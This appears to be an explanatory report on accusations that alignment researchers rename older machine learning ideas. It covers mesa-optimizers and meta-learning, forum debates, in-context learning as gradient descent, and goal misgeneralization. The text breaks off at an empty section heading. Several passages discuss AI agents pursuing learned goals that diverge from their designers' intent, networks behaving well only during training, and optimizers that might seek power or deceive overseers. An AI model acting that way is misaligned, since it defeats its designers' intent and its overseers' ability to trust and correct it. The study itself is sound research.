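# Accusations that alignment researchers reinvent established machine learning concepts

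## The two charges and the research communities behind them

AI alignment is the field of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Most of the systems that alignment researchers study, and many of their tools, come from machine learning, the much older and larger discipline of building programs that learn from data. The two fields overlap in subject matter but have partly separate vocabularies, and people in each have accused the other of taking ideas without crediting their source.

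The first charge is that alignment researchers give new names to existing machine learning concepts. Critics compare "mesa-optimizer" to older work on networks that learn a learning algorithm, "superposition" to distributed representations, and "grokking" to earlier reports of networks that generalized late. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, made a version of the charge on Twitter in 2023 when he welcomed the "time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal signals to find out what information they hold, and specialists in language processing had been using probes since about 2016. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes the remark along with several similar ones.

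The counter-charge is that academics took ideas first worked out on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much early alignment work appeared, and wrote them up without credit. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, comes close to this charge in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026). He argues that machine learning absorbed alignment concepts such as situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is running in) "without most people noticing the confusion". Ngo is complaining about how people understood the concepts, and he does not say that anyone withheld credit. His essay therefore supports the claim that ideas moved from the forums into machine learning, but leaves open whether the people who used them acknowledged the source.

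### Where each community publishes

Academic machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover the whole field, while the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main meetings for natural language processing, the branch that deals with text. Reviewers, who typically do not know the authors' names, assess each finished paper, and the conference accepts or rejects it. Reviewers expect a discussion of related work and can mark a paper down for omitting relevant precedents.

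The check depends on what the reviewers have read, and academic machine learning is itself divided into subfields. An earlier analysis by Saphra found that over three times as many papers in the ICML 2020 proceedings referred to the computer vision conference CVPR as to any ACL conference. A method that was routine among language researchers could look new to a reviewer who worked on images. When critics say that machine learning already had an idea, often only one branch of the field had it.

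On the alignment forums, LessWrong (launched in 2009) and the AI Alignment Forum (2018), authors can post without peer review, and readers criticize the work afterwards in the comments. Authors link to whatever they have read but don't have to certify that they searched the literature. This suits half-formed ideas and quick exchanges, but an idea can circulate for years without anyone checking it against a textbook.

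Some of the separation was deliberate. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that some members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability findings at all because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. This bears on the counter-charge, since academics have a better excuse for not citing a result that its discoverers chose to keep out of the academic record than for overlooking a conference paper.

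Company research groups make up the remaining community. Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles on the website Distill that tried to explain image-recognition networks piece by piece. Chris Olah, who led that work, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research that explains a network's behavior by its internal computations. Several of the people involved later moved to Anthropic and continued with the Transformer Circuits thread, a series on language models. Reports in such series are as long and detailed as academic papers and often more influential, but no outside reviewer decides whether they appear.

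The two communities clashed most visibly over interpretability, and the timing of their work explains much of the friction. Language researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. The Circuits researchers moved from computer vision to language in 2021. Until mid-2023, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, their community shared most of its results on blogs, the alignment forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers did not know that this community existed. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, in turn, had little chance of learning about the earlier work, because popular guides to the field often began their literature surveys in 2021 or 2022.

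Mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences around 2023, so the two groups had to read each other's work. Most of the public complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote date from that year. BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide in 2023, and ICML hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024.

Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the academic side of this history, though they discussed it with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading figure on the other side. Their chronology covers only interpretability. The more theoretical part of alignment, which produced terms like "mesa-optimizer", had a longer and more awkward time trying to win over machine learning researchers. Ngo describes years of work to restate its concepts in terms those researchers would accept, including his own 2022 paper, and he now thinks the community put too much effort into this.

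### Four accusations

People who say that someone has "reinvented" an idea may mean any of four things, and evidence for one does little to establish the others. The remarks that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected include an example of each.

Renaming means giving a new term to an idea that already has one, knowingly or not. One example of this charge is the 2024 suggestion that "mechanistic interpretability" is just a sexier way of saying "interpretability". An author can rename an idea openly by citing the older term and explaining why a new one seems better.

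Independent rediscovery means reaching a result without knowing that someone else reached it earlier. In 2024 Tim Davidson wrote that he was watching the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover that a network's internal states can lie on surfaces with unusual shapes. He found this both exciting and concerning, and he pointed readers to existing work so they could skip some steps. Rediscovery wastes effort, but it isn't dishonest, and reaching a result by a second route can help confirm it.

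The charge of failing to cite earlier work is narrower and easier to check, and it can be right even if a paper's results are new. In 2023, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a paper on reading and controlling language models through their internal representations. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called the work important but objected that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

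A work overstates its novelty when it claims to be more original than it is. Also in 2023, Yoav Artzi responded to a reported ability of language models by pointing to a 2014 paper on word meanings and saying the ability was "likely not new". He granted that current models probably do it much better. A paper can cite every precedent and still overstate its novelty by describing a modest extension as a discovery.

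All of these are single social media posts, mostly prompted by a particular paper or result. They show that specialists held the grievance, but not how common the fault was or whether alignment researchers commit it more often than, say, vision researchers who start working on language. Ngo credits mainstream researchers with pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and better grounded in existing literature. His concession carries some weight because he regrets much of his community's engagement with machine learning.

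### Four questions for each case

Whichever community is accused, the charge raises four separate questions about the disputed idea. Are the two versions the same idea? Which came first? Did the later work cite the earlier work? What did the later work add?

Whether two terms mean the same thing is usually the hardest question to settle. They can refer to the same phenomenon but explain it differently. One can also name a special case of the other, as "pneumonia" does for "infection", and is then not a new name for the same idea. A useful test is to check whether each term's definition covers the standard examples of the other. If only one does, the newer term is narrower or broader than the older one, and the charge of renaming needs qualifying.

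Dates alone don't always settle who came first, because an idea and the term for it can appear at different times. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" entered public use with the Circuits thread in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that language researchers had occasionally written of "mechanisms" inside networks before that, as Belinkov did in his 2018 doctoral thesis. Publication dates also mislead, because a conference paper may come out months after its authors finished it, while a forum post is dated the day it goes up.

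A later work may omit an earlier one, list it in a string of references, or explain how the two relate. Critics tend to treat the second case as an omission. Authors often add references after someone complains, so the version of a paper matters too. The reference list is also the best available evidence on whether a rediscovery was independent, because a group that cited a precedent in one paper can hardly claim not to have known about it in the next.

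A work's novelty depends partly on its audience. Saphra and Wiegreffe judge the mechanistic approach "crucial and novel within computer vision", where the dominant method of the time highlighted the pixels that most affected an output. In language research, they argue, the same goals and methods continued existing work. Yet they credit the newcomers with a real advance there in explaining how pairs of attention heads work together. These heads are the components that let a language model draw information from other positions in a text, and earlier work had described them individually.

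### Who counts as an alignment researcher

The first charge is against alignment researchers, who are a loosely defined group. In this report, an alignment researcher is anyone who works on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, whether at a university, a company, a non-profit or alone. The three disputed terms are associated with quite different groups. "Mesa-optimizer" spread through the AI Alignment Forum. "Superposition", in its current use, owes most to Anthropic's interpretability team. Researchers at OpenAI introduced "grokking", and alignment researchers became interested in it later. Zou, whose paper drew Belinkov's objection, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Critics trace habits such as posting without a literature search to forum culture, but such habits explain little about a paper from a university group.

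Alignment researchers do not see themselves as one group either. Ngo divides the safety community, very roughly, into a part tied to effective altruism, which includes most company safety teams, and a part tied to LessWrong, and he thinks the first has the more confused concepts. *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that the word "alignment" is itself ambiguous between three concepts, each with its own research program, and that work promoting alignment in one sense can be counterproductive in another. It attributes this tension to differences in threat models, methods and values. A charge against "alignment researchers" may therefore be true of the people who coined a term but not of most who now use it.

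### Neural networks in brief

The disputed ideas all concern neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces negative totals with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, which the rule leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the rule replaces with 0.

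The output of a neuron on a particular input is its activation. For a whole layer the calculation is

h = f(Wx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of biases, f the fixed rule and h the resulting list of activations. Weights belong to the network and stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. Activations belong to the input and change every time.

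A list of activations is also called an activation vector, and one can picture it as a point in space. Two neurons give a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron, and a layer of 1,000 neurons gives a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The same geometry applies there, though nobody can visualize it. To measure how far a point lies along some direction, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The point (2, 1) measured along the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. That direction lies between the axes, so it doesn't correspond to any single neuron, but a network can still use it to represent something. A space of n dimensions can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to one another. Much of the argument about superposition concerns what a network does when it has more than n things to represent.

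Training sets the weights. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a procedure called gradient descent lowers it step by step. At each step the procedure works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

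Suppose a network has a single weight w, predicts w × x, and uses squared error as its loss. If the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, a starting weight of 1 gives a prediction of 2 and a loss of 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, which raises the prediction to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Training a large language model uses the same procedure with billions of weights, usually with refinements to the size of each step.

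Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right on examples held back from training. Researchers use test accuracy to measure generalization because a network that has memorized its training data can score 100 percent on that data and do no better than guessing on the test examples. Gradient descent responds only to the loss on the training data. Many different internal computations can achieve the same low loss, and the procedure does not specify which one the network ends up with.

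## Mesa-optimizers and earlier work on learned learning algorithms

Gradient descent might produce a network that carries out a search. A network trained on mazes could store a good turn for every junction it has met, or it could try out possible paths internally each time and pick one that reaches the exit. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and said they had coined the term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, supported their work. Critics point out that machine learning researchers had by then spent three decades studying networks that learn how to learn.

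### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition concerns internal structure, behavior alone can't settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, since training optimized them for low error but they don't optimize anything while labeling a picture.

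Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for ones that give a low loss. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer, and calls the loss or reward it optimizes the base objective. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion by which it scores its options is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to give good results in training.

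The "mesa" in "mesa-optimizer" comes from an article by Joe Cheal that proposed it as the opposite of "meta". In meta-optimization, people build a system whose task is to produce or improve an optimizer. Lehman (2025) describes a recent example from *Nature*, in which Oh and colleagues report an algorithm that creates a state-of-the-art algorithm for reinforcement learning, which trains a system, or agent, by rewarding good actions. A mesa-optimizer, by contrast, can have any task, and it searches only because searching turned out to help.

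Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged renaming a concept from outside machine learning. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, they proposed replacing "optimization daemons", a term used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that supported them. The term had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, and it made the optimizer sound too much like a person. The idea was that evolution selected brains for passing on genes, but the brains then pursued goals of their own, which led some people not to have children. Because "mesa-optimizer" descends from arguments about evolution, it is less likely that Hubinger and colleagues simply relabeled meta-learning.

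### Learning to learn before 2019

Meta-learning is training a system to learn new tasks quickly. The idea goes back at least to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis considered genetic programming, in which a computer evolves programs by mutation and selection. He proposed applying the method to the programs that carry out this evolution, so that they would also get better at improving solutions.

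Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell built a neural version in 2001. They used a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations from one step to the next and so has a memory. They gave the network examples from one mathematical function after another and supplied the correct answer to each example one step late. After training, with its weights frozen, the network could learn an unfamiliar function of the same family from a modest number of examples. Gradient descent had produced a learning procedure that ran entirely in the network's activations.

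In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do the job of gradient descent. It took in a second network's gradients and output changes to that network's weights. On problems like those it had trained on, it beat standard hand-written rules. The same year, two groups applied recurrent meta-learning to reinforcement learning. Yan Duan and colleagues gave an agent its past actions and rewards as inputs and preserved its memory between attempts at a task, so that it could use earlier attempts to do better on later ones. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a very similar design and reported that the trained network ran its own reinforcement learning procedure, different from the one that had trained it. They also tested whether the agent used a model of its environment or only repeated actions that had been rewarded, and its choices looked like those of an agent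 with a model.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues, also at DeepMind, explained in 2019 why such procedures should appear. When a network with memory trains on many tasks, it achieves the lowest loss by making the best possible use of its observations, given how common each kind of task is, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal behavior. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a review that Wang co-wrote, credits Ortega's group and two other groups with showing that meta-learning can construct Bayes-optimal learning algorithms. Ortega's group also argued that a network may learn to learn even when its designers never set up a meta-learning task. This is close to the unrequested optimization that Hubinger and colleagues described a month later.

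### Two slot machines

A small example shows how a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. Suppose that of two slot machines, A and B, one pays out on 90 percent of pulls and the other on 10 percent, and a coin flip before each game decides which is which. A recurrent network with a single memory neuron plays the game. The neuron's activation, h, starts at 0. After each pull the network receives four inputs, one for each possible event, and the input for the event that occurred is 1 while the others are 0. Training has fixed the weights so that

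new h = old h + (A paid) − (A did not pay) − (B paid) + (B did not pay).

The network pulls A if h is 0 or more and B otherwise.

Suppose B is the good machine in this game. The network pulls A and gets nothing, so h falls to −1. It switches to B and wins, and h falls to −2. B then fails once, as the good machine does one time in ten, and h rises to −1. The network stays with B and wins again, and h returns to −2. Had A been the good machine, the same weights would most likely have kept the network on A from the start. Only h differs inside the network between the two games.

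The number h also contains all the information the pulls provide about which machine is good. Each unit of h changes the odds by a factor of nine (90 percent divided by 10 percent), so at −2 the odds are 81 to 1 that B is the good machine, a probability of about 99 percent. This is the Bayes-optimal behavior that Ortega's group predicted.

The network has learned which machine pays better, but it does not meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer because it keeps a tally and applies a rule, without generating candidate plans or scoring them against an objective. Real meta-trained networks are much larger, and some may well search, but learning alone does not show that they do.

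### What the 2019 paper cited and what it added

The paper contradicts the claim that alignment researchers overlooked this literature. Hubinger and colleagues open their related-work section with meta-learning, discuss the experiments by Wang and Duan, and write that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of anything in machine learning. They cite Andrychowicz's paper as an example of meta-optimization, and cite it again with Duan's as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They are careful to attribute to Wang and Duan the claim that the trained networks were themselves doing optimization or reinforcement learning.

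Critics have a better case about the older work. The reference list includes neither Schmidhuber nor Hochreiter, so a reader new to the subject would think that learned learning algorithms dated from 2016. It also omits Ortega's report, but that was only a month old. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the five authors, led a 2020 study of Bayes-optimal meta-learning with Ortega as a co-author, so the groups were soon in direct contact.

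Hubinger and colleagues added the question of what would happen if an optimizer appeared when nobody wanted one, and what it would optimize. Meta-learning researchers had little reason to ask this, because they wanted adaptable networks and designed their training to produce them. An agent trained to find doors, for instance, might search for red things instead if every door it saw in training was red. Hubinger and colleagues called the task of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective "inner alignment", and they worried most about a network that behaves well only during training.

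They also tried to say when training would favor internal search. Their argument assumes a base optimizer with a fixed budget P of optimization power, counted in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. The environment contains N different situations, and each of them calls for its own policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the budget. The remainder goes into preparing responses in advance, and all N situations have to share it. The optimization power available in each situation is then

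(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, let f(x) be 10x. The expression becomes P/N + x(1 − 10/N). With fewer than 10 situations, each bit of internal search takes away more than it adds, so training should favor stored responses. With more than 10, internal search has the advantage, which grows as the environment gets more varied. The authors call this a toy model and admit that its assumptions are questionable. They add that a preference for simple networks should also favor search, because a method for solving any maze is shorter to write down than every turn of one very long maze. A penalty on computing time should work against search.

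The paper reports no experiments. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer without a precise general definition of the term. Within about a year, their readers were arguing over this question.

### The 2020 dispute over Botvinick's results

*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a 2020 LessWrong post, summarizes an interview with Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of Wang's. According to the post, his group trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and found, apparently to its surprise, that the networks had developed a second learning algorithm, which Botvinick described as emerging "out of thin air". One of the tasks came from an experiment in which monkeys earned juice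 by looking at the right one of two images while the odds kept changing. The network's performance continued to improve within a task after the researchers had fixed its weights.

Many readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers were likely. According to Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter summarizing work in the field, the post had received more votes from Alignment Forum members than any before it. Shah objected that the result was "extremely basic RL [reinforcement learning] theory". The best policy for a slot-machine problem has to depend on which pulls have paid so far, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so one should expect it to find a policy that does this. He compared it to an agent that plays the video game Pong and looks at where the ball is before moving. He argued that anyone who knew this had no reason to change their mind about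 mesa-optimization, and he blamed the community rather than the post's author.

One reader replied that even machine learning experts often know little about reinforcement learning, so a clear explanation was welcome. Shah answered that he objected only to people treating a predictable result as important evidence, not to explanations. Another reader worried that Shah's tone would discourage people from reporting what researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI said.

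The post's author asked why, if the result was so elementary, it had surprised the researchers, nearly all of whom had published in machine learning before. Duan's paper also described a learned agent that itself acts as a learning algorithm, and Shah did not dispute that description. He conceded that he didn't understand why the researchers were surprised, and that their surprise counted against his claim that the result would be obvious to specialists. But he noted that the DeepMind paper was addressed to neuroscientists, to whom the result may have been new.

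Hubinger himself agreed with much of the criticism. He had voted for the post although he thought that none of it was new and that it gave no evidence about the networks' internal structure. Another commenter suggested that the network might be following a crude rule, such as usually picking whichever image had given the most reward in the last ten steps. Someone else replied, citing Ortega's report among others, that researchers had evidence of networks that do better than this by tracking the quantities an ideal statistician would. The slot-machine player above does the same with one number and no search, so both commenters could be right.

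Shah traced part of the confusion to the word "search". He had read it in the 2019 paper as one illustration of learning in general, while most people he talked to took it literally. If any ability to learn counts as mesa-optimization, then every generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can make the claim more or less likely. Under the literal reading, good behavior on slot machines is not evidence of mesa-optimization.

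Shah, writing from within the alignment community, made the complaint about reinvention more sharply than most outsiders have. The objection applies much more to the people who voted for the post than to the 2019 paper, which had cited Wang's and Duan's work without astonishment. The episode also shows how the forums' system of criticism after publication works. The moderator who had highlighted the post withdrew most of the endorsement, but only after the post had topped the rankings.

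### Gradient descent inside transformers

Academic researchers took up the term a few years later in work on transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. It was unclear how models did this until von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for a simple case in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*.

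Take the problem of fitting a rule y = Wx to N examples. The squared-error loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from W = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It multiplies each earlier input by the new one to measure how well they match, then adds up the earlier answers, weighted by those products. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a learning rate of 0.4, the prediction for x = 4 is 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12, which matches the rule y = 3x. A less suitable learning rate would have needed more steps, and each extra layer can perform one.

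This proves only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training reaches them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer network on an endless supply of random problems with ten examples each, then compared its predictions on 10,000 new problems with those of one gradient step. The predictions agreed almost perfectly. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched those worked out by hand. When inputs came from a wider range than in training, both methods got worse together. Deeper networks outperformed ordinary gradient descent and behaved like a variant of it that also transforms the inputs along the way. The agreement was looser for standard attention, which passes the match scores through a further function called softmax.

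The authors wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". They cited Hubinger and colleagues for this newer term and, in a single sentence on the same page, ten works on learning a learning algorithm, from Schmidhuber in 1987 to 2021. However, they trained the network only on small learning problems, so it had to learn in context to score well. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used a more natural test, in which the networks only had to predict the next element of a sequence, much as language models do. The sequences came from artificial systems that evolve by fixed equations, some nonlinear and some only partly visible to the network.

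The early layers of the trained networks paired each element with the one before it, which in effect turned the sequence into a set of training examples. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already described this copying step in language models. Later layers then fitted a model to those pairs by reducing its squared error. Simplified one-layer networks matched a single gradient step almost exactly. For deeper simplified networks, the authors found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head that could replace the original 3,200, but they had trouble interpreting it and turned to probes. The probes recovered more accurate estimates of the next element at successive layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the fit. Seven-layer networks with standard attention made about the same errors as seven steps of the authors' proposed algorithm, whose settings had been tuned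 for accuracy rather than to imitate the network.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that such analyses depend on linear regression, a special input format and attention without softmax. It also traces the mathematical link between linear attention and gradient descent to work from 1964. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the claim in its title for a single layer of simplified attention. Shah's argument applies here too, because if a gradient step is the best such a layer can do, it should not be surprising that training finds it.

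### Does a squared-error objective count?

Readers of the transformer results on the alignment forums disagreed about whether these were the mesa-optimizers people had worried about. Some thought not, because the inner objective is only to fit a model to the data in the prompt. Arguments that an optimizer might seek power or deceive its overseers assume that it rates outputs by their consequences in the world, which a least-squares fit does not do. Others replied that the 2019 definition requires a search and an objective but not a concern with consequences, and that a stricter definition would exclude even gradient descent.

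A subtler objection is that the network doesn't represent an objective at all, even a harmless one. The attention layer in the example multiplies and adds, and the result equals a gradient step on squared error. No component of the layer represents squared error, so there is nothing one could replace with absolute error, for example, to make the layer optimize that instead. If a fixed calculation counts as optimizing whatever function it happens to improve, then every program optimizes something, including the bottle cap's equivalent in code. A participant who had defended the label found this persuasive but asked where to draw the line. A circuit that could switch among three objectives on command seems closer to an optimizer, but it's hard to say how many objectives it would need to count as one.

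The objection is reasonable, since the definition requires an explicitly represented objective. Still, the experiments weaken one reason for dismissing the 2019 argument, the claim that gradient descent would never produce anything as complex as an internal optimization procedure. They don't show that such a procedure would optimize for anything outside the prompt.

Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa" more loosely than its inventors did. They chose the word to stress that the network had acquired the mechanism in training, but they then designed a "mesa-layer" that solves the least-squares problem in a single step. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of large language model theory, lists a 2025 successor named MesaNet. Engineers deliberately build the optimization into these designs, which is what the word's inventors meant it to exclude.

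### Planning in Sokoban agents

Better evidence of literal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead. In early 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent agent on Sokoban without giving it a planner or a model of the game. The agent behaved as if it planned, and it solved more levels when given extra time to compute before moving.

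Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues examined the internal activations of an agent of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained probes to predict from these activations the direction in which the agent would later push a box off each square and the direction from which it would step onto each square. The probes could recover whole routes before the agent had moved. By altering the activations to encode a different route, the researchers could steer the agent along it, so the plans were guiding its behavior. The network built plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles a search method that programmers have long written by hand.

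This provides the evidence about internal structure that Hubinger had found missing from the Botvinick discussion. The agent also learned to search through ordinary training on rewards, although Guez's group had chosen a design that allowed this. The study doesn't show a mesa-objective that conflicts with the base objective, because the plans it found were for solving the puzzle.

### How the renaming charge holds up

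"Mesa-optimizer" and "meta-learned network" mean different things. The slot-machine player learns without searching. A network that searched through chess moves from scratch at every turn and remembered nothing between turns would be a mesa-optimizer, even though it wouldn't learn. The concepts overlap when a network learns by running an optimization procedure internally, as Hochreiter, Wang and Duan claimed or implied theirs did. In those cases, the critics are right that the phenomenon already had a name.

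They are also right about who came first. Networks that learned with frozen weights existed in 2001, and Guez's planning agent predates the 2019 paper by several months. The worry that a trained optimizer might pursue a goal of its own has a separate history. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged the forum term "optimization daemons" as the predecessor to that idea.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) cited recent work well but cited work from before 2016 poorly. Von Oswald and colleagues credited both the alignment literature and the earlier work on learned learning algorithms, so in this case academics who adopted a term from the alignment community acknowledged its source.

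"Risks from Learned Optimization" was new in distinguishing the training objective from the objective a network might learn, and in its argument about when the two would differ. The paper did not discover learned optimization or claim to. The accusation of reinvention is fair against some forum readers in 2020, who thought they were watching that discovery happen.

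## Inner alignment, distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

The 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers distinguished the objective that training optimizes from the objective a network learns. Critics have said that this idea, too, is old work under a new name. When alignment researchers began testing it in experiments, they settled on the term "goal misgeneralization" and dropped a condition from the 2019 paper.

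### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the problem with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't favor either goal. The two goals lead to different behavior in new mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects aren't doors.

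| The agent reaches | Score if the goal is doors | Score if the goal is red things |
|---|---|---|
| a red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| a blue door (new mazes) | 1 | 0 |
| a red object that isn't a door (new mazes) | 0 | 1 |

Hubinger and colleagues call the agent robustly aligned if it goes to the blue doors and pseudo-aligned if it goes to the other red objects. It might also fail to navigate the maze and reach neither. Going to the red objects is the more worrying failure because the agent can still find its way through a maze. They write that "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

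The paper distinguishes inner alignment, where the learned objective matches the reward, from outer alignment, where the reward captures what the designers want. If the designers wanted an agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, including a cupboard door, an agent that learned to seek doors perfectly would be an outer alignment failure.

Strictly speaking, inner alignment applies only to mesa-optimizers, which search internally. But an agent that steered toward the nearest red patch would fail in the same mazes without any internal search. Hubinger and colleagues said in a footnote that they didn't know whether a system needs search to have a coherent objective.

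### The case that it is only distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. One commenter on the alignment forums complained that it took effort to find out that "inner alignment" mostly meant generalization error, the ordinary term for doing worse on new data than on training data. Another replied that the two were related but not the same, and that a field needs precise terms.

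Critics can also point to the older ideas of shortcut learning and underspecification. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works in training but isn't the one the designers intended. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Underspecification means that many different networks fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use. Both ideas apply to the red-door agent. The training mazes left its task underspecified, and it learned a shortcut that failed when the distribution shifted.

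"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) concedes most of this. Its related-work section states that "inner alignment is a robustness problem" and describes pseudo-alignment as "a particular way in which a learned system can fail to be robust". It calls a dataset with too little information to identify a concept "a common problem in machine learning". It compares this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward from its behavior but several rewards can often explain the same behavior. It cites 2016 work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on that problem.

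However, Hubinger and colleagues described a case in which the data do show which goal is being rewarded. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the agent is rewarded for the light. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay before the reward shows that the reward is for the light, but training selects networks by their behavior, which is the same for both agents.

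Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a game they built at DeepMind. The agent earned rewards for collecting apples and penalties when monsters caught it. It could pick up shields for protection, but they earned no reward. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake.

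The forum post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* objects to the category on different grounds. A virus does no optimizing, but it can become badly adapted when its environment changes. If a shift can cause the failure without an inner optimizer, it is odd to blame the optimizer when there is one. The post argues that once the outer objective is right, only imperfect optimization can produce an inner failure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the objective. If the objective in the maze was "reach doors", the designers got it right and the agent learned the wrong thing, but if it was "score well in these mazes", the designers were at fault for choosing an objective that left out blue doors.

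### When competence survives

The main reply to the charge that "inner alignment" is just a new name for distribution shift is that the term refers to failures in which the system stays competent. Shah and colleagues show the difference with a single agent, which earns rewards by visiting colored spheres in an order it has to discover. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own rewards.

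Both failures come from distribution shift, but only the second is goal misgeneralization, which the paper calls a "strict subset" of generalization failures. The distinction matters in practice because the agent that followed the bad partner scored far worse than one moving at random, whereas an agent that is merely stuck does little harm.

The reply is weaker for systems that only classify. An appendix to the same paper lists Ribeiro's snow detector as an example of goal misgeneralization, along with a skin-cancer classifier that tended to label lesions malignant when the photograph included a ruler. By that standard nearly every shortcut qualifies, since a network that relies on snow must be good at detecting snow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) restrict the term to reinforcement learning, where knowledge of how the environment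 works can be roughly separated from knowledge of what earns reward. They say this separation is difficult in supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples. Their narrower definition is easier to defend against the charge that it renames an existing concept.

### How the idea changed names

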